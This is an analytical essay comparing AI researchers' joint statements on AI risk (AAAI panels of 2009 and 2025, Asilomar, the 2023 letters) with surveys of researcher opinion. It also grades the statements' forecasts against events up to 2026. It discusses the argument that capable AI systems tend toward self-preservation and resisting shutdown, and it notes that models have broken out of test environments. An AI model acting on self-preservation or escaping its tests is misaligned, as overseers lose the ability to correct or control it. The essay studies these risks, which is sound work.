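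The first step is the best supported. Programmers often meet small cases of the same mistake, like the vacuum cleaner in Russell's 2015 research agenda that would dump dirt in order to collect it again. The second step does not follow from the first alone, because an objective can be slightly wrong without being dangerous. A navigation system that gives slightly too much weight to speed and too little to scenery has a misspecified goal but endangers nobody. Getting from "hard to specify" to a disaster also requires showing that people would fail to notice and repair the serious errors before the system became too powerful to repair.

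Conitzer and Russell called self-preservation and the acquisition of resources "logical necessities for pursuing almost any objective". They wrote "almost", and Russell himself has worked on an exception. Suppose an AI assistant is about to book a flight. It estimates a 70% chance that the booking is worth 10 points to its user and a 30% chance that it would leave the user 10 points worse off. Booking at once is worth 4 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant waits and lets the user cancel, the good bookings go ahead and the bad ones don't, so waiting is worth 7 on average and the assistant does better by leaving the user in charge.

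If *U* is the uncertain value of an action to the user, letting the user decide is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). This is at least as good as acting at once, which is worth the average of *U*, or doing nothing, which is worth 0. But the result holds only if the user judges correctly and the system aims to do what the user wants. If the system becomes certain that *U* is positive, asking adds nothing. Self-preservation is therefore a strong tendency for systems with fixed goals, and engineers might be able to design some of it away. Nobody had shown by 2025 that they could do this for large language models, whose goals nobody writes down.

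Conitzer and Russell gave no probability or date, and cited no sources for the argument itself. They called its conclusion the "obvious consequence" of making machines more capable than people, which is a stronger claim than three short steps can justify. Still, a reader who disagrees can point to the step that fails, which readers of the 2009 report could not do with its scepticism.

### Present and future harms

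Conitzer and Russell spent much of the chapter trying to end the quarrel between people who study AI ethics and people who study AI safety. They said it was misleading to hold, as people usually do, that the first group worries about present harms, such as discrimination, and the second about future ones, such as extinction. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian is unsafe today, and it would be unethical to build a system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. Software that recommends videos and gradually draws people into conspiracy theories raises both kinds of concern. Conitzer and Russell also noted that the two groups had long campaigned together against autonomous weapons.

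Conitzer and Russell are right that the words overlap. But "Stochastic Parrots" raised a concern about attention and money, and a better definition does not produce more of either. A university with one post must still choose between someone who studies biased hiring software and someone who studies whether AI systems would resist being switched off. Conitzer and Russell made a better argument with their examples of old problems that more capable AI had made worse. Romance scammers could now change their faces automatically during a video call. Researchers had turned a program for designing drugs into one for designing poisons just by reversing a sign, so that it sought toxicity instead of avoiding it. If the same growth in capability increases both present and future dangers, some research will help with both.

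Some critics suspect that companies talk about extinction to distract people from the harms the companies already cause. Conitzer and Russell replied that one can "reasonably wonder" whether a company benefits from the idea that its product will end humanity. They did concede that a belief in inevitable disaster can discourage people from doing anything about it.

The contrast with the first panel's report is large:

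| | 2009 interim report | 2025 ethics and safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | Horvitz and Selman, for the whole panel | Conitzer and Russell, as chapter chairs |
| Large-scale loss of control | Overall scepticism | A serious concern, with an argument |
| Source of the concern | Novels, films and futurists | Turing and the difficulty of specifying goals |
| Criminal misuse of AI | No known cases | Scams, deepfakes and help in planning an attack |
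| Verification | Worth more research | Perhaps "hopeless in the age of neural networks" |

The last row shows that not every change was an improvement. In 2009 the panel hoped that researchers could check in advance what a complex system would do. By 2025 companies had built systems that were far more capable and much harder to check, and Conitzer and Russell could only ask whether formal verification was still possible. They also asked what early signs might warn that AI systems were "escaping human control", a question the 2009 chairs would probably have considered a subject for fiction.

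However, some of the difference comes from who wrote the two texts. Horvitz and Selman were summarising the views of 25 people, whereas two signatories of the pause letter wrote the 2025 chapter. If Rossi had given the chapter to Etzioni, its section on loss of control might have been shorter and less urgent. The comparison shows that AAAI was willing to publish the argument under its own name, which it had not done before, but not how far the views of the average member of the panel or the profession had moved.

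### What the survey found about AGI

AAAI's survey could have helped here, since it went to the society's wider community. The results that journalists reported most came from the AGI chapter. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also reported that 70% opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, and that 82% thought AGI should be under public control if private companies developed it.

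In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) quoted the first two results and praised the approach behind them. They distinguished surveys that collect researchers' predictions from those that collect their reflections on their own field, and put AAAI's in the second group, although its question about scaling plainly called for a prediction.

The question behind the 76% was about only one route to AGI. A researcher who expected somebody to invent a better method within three years would have answered "very unlikely" and still thought AGI was close. The answer also does not measure how dangerous AGI would be. Many readers nevertheless took the 76% to show whether AGI was near. Fortune (2025) contrasted it with forecasts from company heads, including Dario Amodei's that AGI could arrive as early as 2026, and wrote that most academics seemed to back Yann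 LeCun's doubts about language models. Etzioni had made the same kind of mistake with his 2016 survey.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. By early 2025 companies were already training language models to reason at length before answering, and a respondent could have counted this as a current approach or a new one. "AGI" is ambiguous too. According to The Decoder, the panel acknowledged that the field had neither a formal definition of AGI nor an agreed test for it. Rossi told Brodsky in *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM's website, that "different people mean different things" by the term. Some of the agreement may therefore come from people interpreting the question differently.

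The panel gave technical reasons for its doubts. The Decoder listed several abilities that the panel found missing or weak in existing systems: planning over long periods, learning continuously, remembering particular events, reasoning about causes and dealing with the physical world. Rossi noted that some models could solve Mathematics Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but failed at sums an elementary school pupil could do. She favoured combining neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programs follow explicit logical rules, so that the rules could check what the network produced. IBM had a research project on this approach, which gave her relevant expertise but also a stake in the answer.

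Other respondents shared her preference. In the chapter on reasoning, 61.8% said that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic. The Decoder called this a strong consensus, but 37% chose between half and three quarters, while 24.8% chose three quarters or more. Since no answers fell between a quarter and a half, most of the 37% had probably ticked an option marked "50%". People with no firm opinion often pick the middle option, and if even a third of the 37% chose it for that reason, the consensus looks considerably weaker.

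The choice between an acceptable balance of risk and benefit and the direct pursuit of AGI favored the first option, since hardly anyone wants an unacceptable balance. Amodei could have chosen it while running a company that was trying to build AGI. Surprisingly, 23% chose the direct pursuit of AGI.

### Views on halting research

The survey's finding that 70% opposed a halt is the nearest thing to a vote by AAAI's community on the idea behind the pause letter, but the two proposals differed. FLI had asked for a pause of at least six months, whereas RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) described the survey's proposal as a halt until researchers had methods for fully controlling AGI. Developing those methods could take decades or prove impossible, so someone who supported a short pause might well oppose this halt. RTInsights also reported that the majority either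 did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. If so, some opponents might have supported a halt that they thought could be enforced.

The 70% opposition also means that up to 30% supported an open-ended halt to AGI research or were undecided. Even if only half of them supported it, that would be a large minority in a society whose members build AI for a living. No earlier AAAI text, including the presidents' letter of 2023, had given any sign of such support.

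The figure for public control deserved more attention than it got. If the same people answered both questions, at least 52% both opposed a halt and wanted AGI under public control, because at most 48% (30% plus 18%) took a different position on one or both. So most respondents would let companies continue the research but take control of the result away from them. This goes much further than the presidents' letter, in which they asked only for regulation of applications. But respondents might have meant anything from strict regulation to nationalisation, and AAAI would need to ask a more detailed question to find out.

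### How many people answered

About a fifth of the survey's 475 responses came from students. AAAI's introduction to the report does not give the number of people invited, so outsiders cannot calculate a response rate. The number of responses is less than 5% of the attendance at AAAI's 2026 conference, which Association Adviser put at 10,000.

Even fewer people were behind any particular result, because respondents chose their topics. AAAI did not state how many chose ethics and safety, but its percentages suggest a number. Ten of the twelve percentages in that chapter's summary correspond to a whole number of people out of 160. For example, 49.38% is 79 people, 58.75% is 94 and 71.88% is 115. No smaller group fits all ten, and the other two percentages fit a group of 159, as if one person had skipped those questions. About 160 people, or a third of the respondents, therefore very likely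 answered. The same method gives 167 for the chapter on AI agents.

| Topic | People who answered | Share of all 475 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | About 262 | 55% | Stated as a percentage |
| AI agents | 167 | 35% | Inferred |
| Ethics and safety | 160 | 34% | Inferred |
| Embodied AI | About 147 | 31% | Stated as a percentage |

This affects the result about scaling. Gizmodo reported that 76% of 475 respondents held that view, which would be 361 people, but this is correct only if everyone answered the questions on AGI. If between 31% and 55% of respondents chose the topic, as with the four in the table, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people. They would have been interested enough in AGI to choose it, and nobody knows whether such people are more or less sceptical than their colleagues.

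In his chapter, Mackworth warned readers that his respondents were self-selected and asked them to keep that bias in mind. But the ethics and safety chapter presents the results as evidence of "a growing consensus" in favour of coordinated and well-funded work. One survey cannot show that a consensus is growing, since there is no earlier one to compare it with. Eighty-nine people agreed that the ethics and safety communities should coordinate more, which was 55.63% of those who answered the question and 19% of everyone who took the survey.

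The summary of the ethics and safety answers also gives no results on the most important questions: whether respondents expected people to lose control of AI, and how likely they thought extinction was. The leading concerns it reports are misinformation (75%), privacy (58.75%) and responsibility (49.38%). Conitzer and Russell made a serious argument that loss of control is a danger, but the accompanying survey does not show how many of their colleagues agreed.

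### Where the panel's disagreements appear

Because each chapter of the report had its own chair, members could disagree without negotiating a common text. Russell could write about machines taking control, while Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was also on the panel, complained in Gizmodo that much of the public discussion of AI was "too accepting of the hype level as accurate". In 2009 the chairs would have had to fit both opinions under a phrase like "overall skepticism". The arguments in the 2025 report were clearer because Conitzer and Russell did not have to soften theirs to make them acceptable to Brooks.

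The report's weakness is that readers have to find the disagreements themselves. The chapters have no votes or minority statements. Rossi wrote that members discussed and commented on the various chapters, but did not explain what happened when somebody objected. The disclaimer attributes the findings to "the panel members" and separates them from the views of their employers, but it does not distinguish the members' views from one another. Readers therefore can't tell whether Brooks agreed with the text on loss of control or rejected it and left it to the people named on the chapter.

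A parallel project by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), which helps American computer scientists set research priorities, was more careful about attribution. CCC held roundtables with AAAI Fellows and other researchers in February and March 2025. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), the resulting report, states that its ideas are those of the CCC task force and not of the people consulted. This made clear that the report was not a consensus of AAAI Fellows, although their reputation presumably still lent it some weight.

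AAAI's panel recorded disagreement among survey respondents much better than disagreement among its own members. In the chapter on agents, 51.5% of respondents considered systems made of several cooperating language models essential for sustainable AI. The summary of written comments on ethics and safety includes comments from people who found the subject too vague or too politically influenced. In December 2025, AAAI began a series of online discussions, the first on AGI, where panel members could also speak under their own names. Ellison said in May 2026 that the report was unfinished and that AAAI planned to add chapters in the coming months. The first panel had also promised a further text, which almost certainly never appeared.

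### The International AI Safety Report

Governments tried a different way of handling disagreement. After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned an international review, chaired by Bengio, of the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, two months before the AAAI report, and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the second, with an advisory panel drawn from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Governments could comment, but the writers decided what to include.

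The writers were meant to summarise the evidence and point out where experts disagreed, without recommending policies. In the 2026 edition, for example, they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control but were improving in relevant ways, such as working on their own for longer. They reported that experts differed greatly over how likely loss of control was. Some considered it implausible, while others thought it likely enough, given how severe it would be, to deserve serious attention.

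Readers of that passage learn that the experts agreed about the present and disagreed about the future. They could not have learned this from the 2009 report, and could learn it from AAAI's 2025 report only by comparing chapters. The method also makes it easier for sceptics to take part, since they don't have to endorse the views of those who are alarmed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contributed to the first edition, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs. They argue that AI is a "normal" technology. Bengio's view is very different, and he and they would probably not sign each other's open letters.

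However, writing that "some experts" hold a view and "others" reject it does not show how many are on each side. The sentence would be accurate if 95 of 100 experts thought loss of control implausible and five thought it likely, if those numbers were reversed, or if the experts were evenly split. A convener who wants to avoid offending anyone can describe every dispute this way, which makes a small minority look as large as a majority. AAAI's survey had the opposite fault. It gave percentages to two decimal places, but its questions left out the main dispute.

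Government backing does not remove selection effects either. Officials choose whom to nominate, and they chose Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement, as chair. The two projects also shared people. Bengio contributed to AAAI's chapter on AGI, and Russell and Dietterich, who sat on Rossi's panel, were senior advisers to the international report's first edition. Government support can also change quickly. Princeton SPIA noted that a few weeks after that edition appeared, US Vice President J.D. Vance gave a speech in Paris that signalled a shift in American policy from AI safety to AI opportunity.

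The missing numbers would be easy to collect. Bengio's writers could each submit an anonymous estimate of the probability of loss of control by a given date. They could then publish the spread of estimates beside the paragraph that describes their disagreement. The 24 members of Rossi's panel could have done the same during one of their monthly calls.

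## Surveys of AI researchers compared with the statements

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has asked AI researchers for the probabilities that the joint statements left out. It contacts people who have recently published at leading AI conferences, regardless of their views on risk, so interest in the subject affects its results less than it affects a conference vote or an open letter. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 survey.

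| Survey | Whom AI Impacts invited | Responses | Response rate | Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | Authors at the same two conferences | 738 | 17% | 5% | 68% |
| 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome did not change in seven years. Over the same period, the wording of prominent statements went from "robust and beneficial" AI to the risk of extinction. This suggests that researchers became more willing to discuss the danger in public, even though the typical researcher did not come to think it more likely. But the median can hide some changes in opinion, because people favor round numbers and many choose 5%. Between 2022 and 2023,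 the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed the same. The pause letter and the extinction statement also came out in 2023.

### The questions about extinction

For the main question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. They divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 each respondent also got one of three direct questions. The broadest was about the probability of AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Another added a limit of 100 years, and the third was about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced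 AI.

| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave about 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if the machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace argued that the result is robust because four versions of the question produced such similar medians. The medians are slightly inconsistent, however. People asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity through a loss of control gave higher answers than people asked how likely it was to do so in any way, even though the first probability cannot exceed the second. Naming a mechanism probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

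The means are further apart. The mean answer was 16.2% for the broad extinction question but only 9% for the question with five outcomes, even though the latter covered any extremely bad result and assumed that very capable machines would exist. Seeing the good outcomes listed beside the bad ones may have lowered the highest estimates.

Wording had a much larger effect on dates. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines that could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines that could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how people read the questions. The answers also depended on the question format. Respondents asked for the year when the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities for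 fixed years implied 34 years.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the complaint that such questions promote the idea of an existential threat. Grace's four versions do not fully resolve this problem, because they all mention extinction and ask for a percentage. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two formats. Those who first saw examples of very unlikely events gave answers nearly a million times lower. The effect may be weaker on AI researchers, who are more used to small numbers, but 5% is still not a precise measurement.

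### How 5% can be both a warning and a minority worry

In the survey, researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or something like it had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Ten answers of 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% would give almost the same result. Their median is also 5%, and the two highest answers pull the mean up to 16.3%. The real answers were about as scattered. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compared AI models' answers with the researchers', reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' estimates ran from 0% to 70%.

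Nine of the ten think humanity will probably be fine, so a journalist could truthfully write that most experts consider the catastrophe unlikely. But six of the ten put the chance at 5% or more, a risk of crashing that few people would accept when boarding a plane, so another journalist could also truthfully write that most experts see a serious danger.

Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* took the second approach and reported that nearly 58% of researchers "agreed" that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences. Those researchers had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The figure understates the share who think such an outcome is possible, because someone who gave it a 1% chance would also agree that AI *could* cause it. It also greatly overstates the share who expect the outcome, because it includes people who gave it a chance as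 low as 5% or 6%.

Eight of the ten imaginary researchers could sincerely sign the 2023 sentence, which gives no probability. Even a 1% chance of extinction would mean far more expected deaths than COVID-19 caused. A researcher who put the chance at 5% might still decline to sign, perhaps because they doubted that early work would help, but a low median estimate does not show that the signatories' views were unusual among their colleagues.

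The survey and the sentence also cover slightly different things. "Severe disempowerment" includes a future in which AI systems run the world and people live on comfortably with no say in it. A researcher who gives that future 3% and extinction 2% would answer 5%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction alone by 2100. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median of 0.38%.

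In another survey they cite, only 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This is much lower than the 58%, but the two figures are hard to compare because many people wouldn't call something "plausible" if they thought it had a 5% chance. Some respondents could therefore have counted as worried in one survey and unworried in the other.

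### Who did not answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. Of those who did, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Without any assumption about the people who did not respond, the share of everyone contacted who would have given that answer could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. If researchers with this level of worry were twice as likely to respond as the others, the true share would be 41%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 73%. Non-response bias of this size could therefore change whether the worried group is a majority, but the bias would have to be much stronger for the group to be tiny.

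AI Impacts took reasonable precautions against a skewed sample. It paid respondents, revealed little about the content before people agreed to take part, and found that most of the groups it could compare responded at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so activists did not make up a large share of the sample. However, respondents who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome, so even a modest excess of them would have raised the results a little.

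The organisers of a public event at Harvard asked attendees nearly the same extinction question that the researchers had answered. Attendees' average answer before the event was 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some of the difference comes from a change to the wording and two more years of AI progress, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

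The surveys also have ties to the statements. Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the 2017 Asilomar conference and later funded CAIS, funded the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace and colleagues thanked Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Dan Hendrycks, among many others, for help with the research. These ties are a reason to check the questions for slant, which readers can do because AI Impacts has published all of them, along with anonymised answers.

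### What researchers name as their main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London objected that AI Impacts had asked the wrong kind of question, treating researchers as people with privileged access to the future and leaving them no room to describe the problem in their own terms. In the summer of 2024 they asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and coded 3,718 written answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%), while existential risk was at 3.4%.

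The UCL team described this as a corrective to the focus on speculative dangers. In their Responsible AI UK article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they answered that the survey "suggests not". Their survey question cannot show that researchers are unconcerned. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might still name misinformation first because it is already happening.

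The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They put alignment and control (4.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. Since one answer could fall into as many as three categories, the combined share for all four is between 4% and 10%. Some of those who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of engineered viruses. But even 10% is a small minority, so the result is good evidence that most AI researchers do not think of extinction first, which was not apparent from the coverage of the 2023 statement.

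O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people to take their survey, without payment, and reported a response rate of 7.6%. That figure matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but they analysed answers from 4,260, or 4.3% of those invited. They recruited people who had published papers in four areas of computer science, including some social scientists who study AI. The sample was broader than AI Impacts' sample of conference authors but even more exposed to non-response.

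They also summarise a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published in 2025. Its response rate was about 8%. Bao and colleagues grouped respondents statistically by the pattern of their answers. The largest group of scientists, 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, compared with 4.4% of the public.

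In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Eric Horvitz, who signed both the optimistic AAAI presidents' letter and the extinction statement, was therefore expressing a fairly common combination of views for an AI researcher. Open letters tend to express only one of these views because a letter usually has one message.

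### Whether AI researchers are the right experts

An estimate of extinction risk combines several judgements. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds AI capable of catastrophic damage, a 20% chance that it then escapes control or is misused, and a 50% chance that humanity fails to recover. Multiplying these gives a 5% risk. If each estimate is off by a factor of two, the true figure could be as low as 0.6% or as high as 40%. Experience building AI systems helps most with estimating the first probability and somewhat with the second. The third depends on governments, armies, medicine and luck, which a computer vision specialist knows little more about than anyone else.

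Researchers' record of forecasting AI progress is mixed. Their combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved by one year in the six years between AI Impacts' first two surveys, then by 13 years in the next 14 months. Either the respondents had missed something or they overreacted to ChatGPT. People close to the field can do better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that a group it calls junior AI professionals made mostly accurate median forecasts for benchmarks of AI research ability in 2025. Three quarters of that group also gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. Their success with benchmarks is some evidence of good judgement, but predicting a test score one year ahead is a very different task from predicting what happens to humanity.

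*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts from a panel polled in April and May. The panel, made up of AI experts and superforecasters (good general forecasters), predicted when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The superforecasters also expected faster progress in software. They thought that by 2028 AI would reach an 80% success rate on programming tasks that take a person eight hours, while the experts thought this would happen by 2030.

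Oddly, the panel's date for office work, 2050, is later than the 2047 that AI Impacts' respondents gave in 2023 for every task, including physical ones. AI advanced a great deal between the two polls, so the difference must come mostly from who was polled and what they were asked. The panel's dates are also much later than the September 2026 warnings by Anthropic employees might suggest, although they don't contradict all of those warnings. Someone could expect such AI in 2050 and still agree with Evan Hubinger that the chance of catastrophe within a decade is above 10%, if they thought it quite possible that the AI would arrive early and be very dangerous.

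Another complaint is that most AI researchers have never studied the arguments about risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but many had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Those who knew the concepts least were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, in which case the median of 5% is low partly because many respondents don't know them. But people who already worry are also more likely to read about the subject, and those who find the arguments silly stop early. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could if half of a random sample read the main arguments for and against before giving their estimates.

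The wariness of speculation that Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell described in AAAI's 2025 report may also lower the estimates. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic who attended an AI safety event that October, academics are still somewhat wary, though it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers are sure AI won't manage soon.

O'Donovan and colleagues prefer to treat researchers' answers as reflections on their field. This is sensible, but it limits what can be concluded from reassuring answers as much as from alarming ones. If AI researchers cannot predict whether a catastrophe will happen, the fact that few of them name one as their main worry is no reason to expect safety. The UCL team nevertheless concluded that policymakers should concentrate on risks already of public concern "rather than speculating on future potential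 risks". The team also asked respondents whether AGI was inevitable, and 51% said it was, which is as bold a prediction as any AI Impacts requested.

### Survey answers beside the statements

AI Impacts tested the AAAI panel's 2009 scepticism about an intelligence explosion fairly directly by asking respondents to judge the argument that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. On more specific questions, the typical respondent was more doubtful about speed. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 60% within 30 years. Researchers in 2023 would mostly have shared the panel's doubts about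 a sudden explosion, but not about a gradual one.

The surveyed researchers also shared some of the panel's irritation with the public. In 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many of these respondents must also have given disaster a noticeable probability, since the questions went to random parts of the same sample. They may have thought the public was worried for the wrong reasons.

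The 2015 letter, which asked only for more research, is the statement that best matches the surveys. By 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. When AI Impacts described Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced system gives people exactly what they ask for and not what they want, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. The typical respondent might therefore hesitate over the 2023 sentence, because its call for a "global priority" implies urgency as well as importance.

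The surveys support neither of the 2023 letters that took firm positions. BCS's claim that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" conflicts with the views of the majority who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The pause letter went further than most researchers wanted. In October 2023, AI Impacts asked what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Only 5% chose "much slower" and 30% "somewhat slower", while 27% preferred the current speed and 39% wanted it faster. Even if everyone who chose either slower option had supported FLI's six-month pause, they would have made up only about a third of the sample.

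Support for slower progress may have grown a great deal since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, compared with the 35% who favoured slower progress three years earlier. Even if the samples were comparable, the two results would not be directly comparable. Frontier development is the work of a few companies, and a researcher could want those companies to slow down while hoping that AI in general advances quickly. The new total also combines people who want a slower pace with people who want a halt, and AAAI's own survey suggested in 2025 that most researchers opposed a halt.

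Asking the 2023 question again at the same conferences would show how much of the change is real. AI Impacts has run at least one survey since 2023. AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in the discussion thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results of the 2024 survey "should be out soon". Papers published in 2026 still used the 2023 answers as their benchmark for what AI researchers believe.

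## Whether the statements foresaw what happened

Few of the sentences in AI researchers' collective statements are predictions that could turn out to be true or false. The one-sentence statement of 2023 sets a priority and gives no date, so no event since then could show it to be wrong. Most of the Asilomar principles are rules. The two AAAI panels did make judgements about how AI would develop, and by December 2026 there was evidence on several of those judgements.

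A forecast is easiest to check if it contains numbers and dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed AI 2027, a scenario they had helped write the year before. They found that AI had advanced about 65% as fast as predicted on the measures they gave, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Nobody can grade the 2009 panel this way, because it gave no dates and wrote "low likelihood" instead of giving a number. The verdicts below are therefore judgements, and some of the claims they assess are closer to advice than to prediction.

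| Claim | Source | By December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's progress is gradual and somewhat disappointing | AAAI panel, 2009 | AI completes software tasks that take people hours or days | Fair about the past, a poor guide to the future |
| An intelligence explosion is unlikely | AAAI panel, 2009 | AI speeds up AI research, but people still direct it | Undecided |
| Large-scale loss of control is unlikely | AAAI panel, 2009 | Models have broken out of test environments, without large-scale harm | Right so far |
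| Criminals and hostile governments might use AI in malware | AAAI panel, 2009 | Hackers use AI to break into computers | Right |
| Machines might display feelings they lack | AAAI panel, 2009 | Many people confide in companion chatbots | Right, as far as anyone can tell |
| Machines need to explain their reasoning | AAAI panel, 2009 | Developers still cannot fully explain what their models do | Right about the need, which remains |
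| People should not assume upper limits on AI | Asilomar principles, 2017 | AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis | Good advice |
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | AAAI survey, 2025 | Progress is fast, and better methods account for much of it | Undecided |
| Combining machine learning with formal reasoning is promising | AAAI panel, 2025 | AI writes long proofs that a computer can check | Right |

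### How AI came to speed up AI research

The 2009 chairs called AI's progress up to then disappointing. They also noticed that companies were putting AI to use faster, and expected ready-made toolkits to bring sophisticated methods to developers well outside the research community. That was perceptive, since most people who build AI products today use models that somebody else trained. But the chairs also used the slow progress to explain why AI was less urgent than genetic engineering had been in 1975, and it proved a poor guide to what followed. According to Understanding AI, the model behind the original ChatGPT could handle programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the figure was 12 hours, more than a thousand times longer.

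The best evidence on the intelligence explosion comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

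AI therefore now speeds up AI research, at least at one leading company, but the size of the effect is much less certain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than much real research.

Readers can't check the whole case, either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR has also criticised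 Anthropic before, finding in May that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

Anthropic went further in the prospectus for its share sale. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. On 10 November, the company stated that it had met this threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive versions of the filing. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so the statement carries more weight than a blog post would. But companies also fill prospectuses with warnings to protect themselves, and this statement is partly a forecast.

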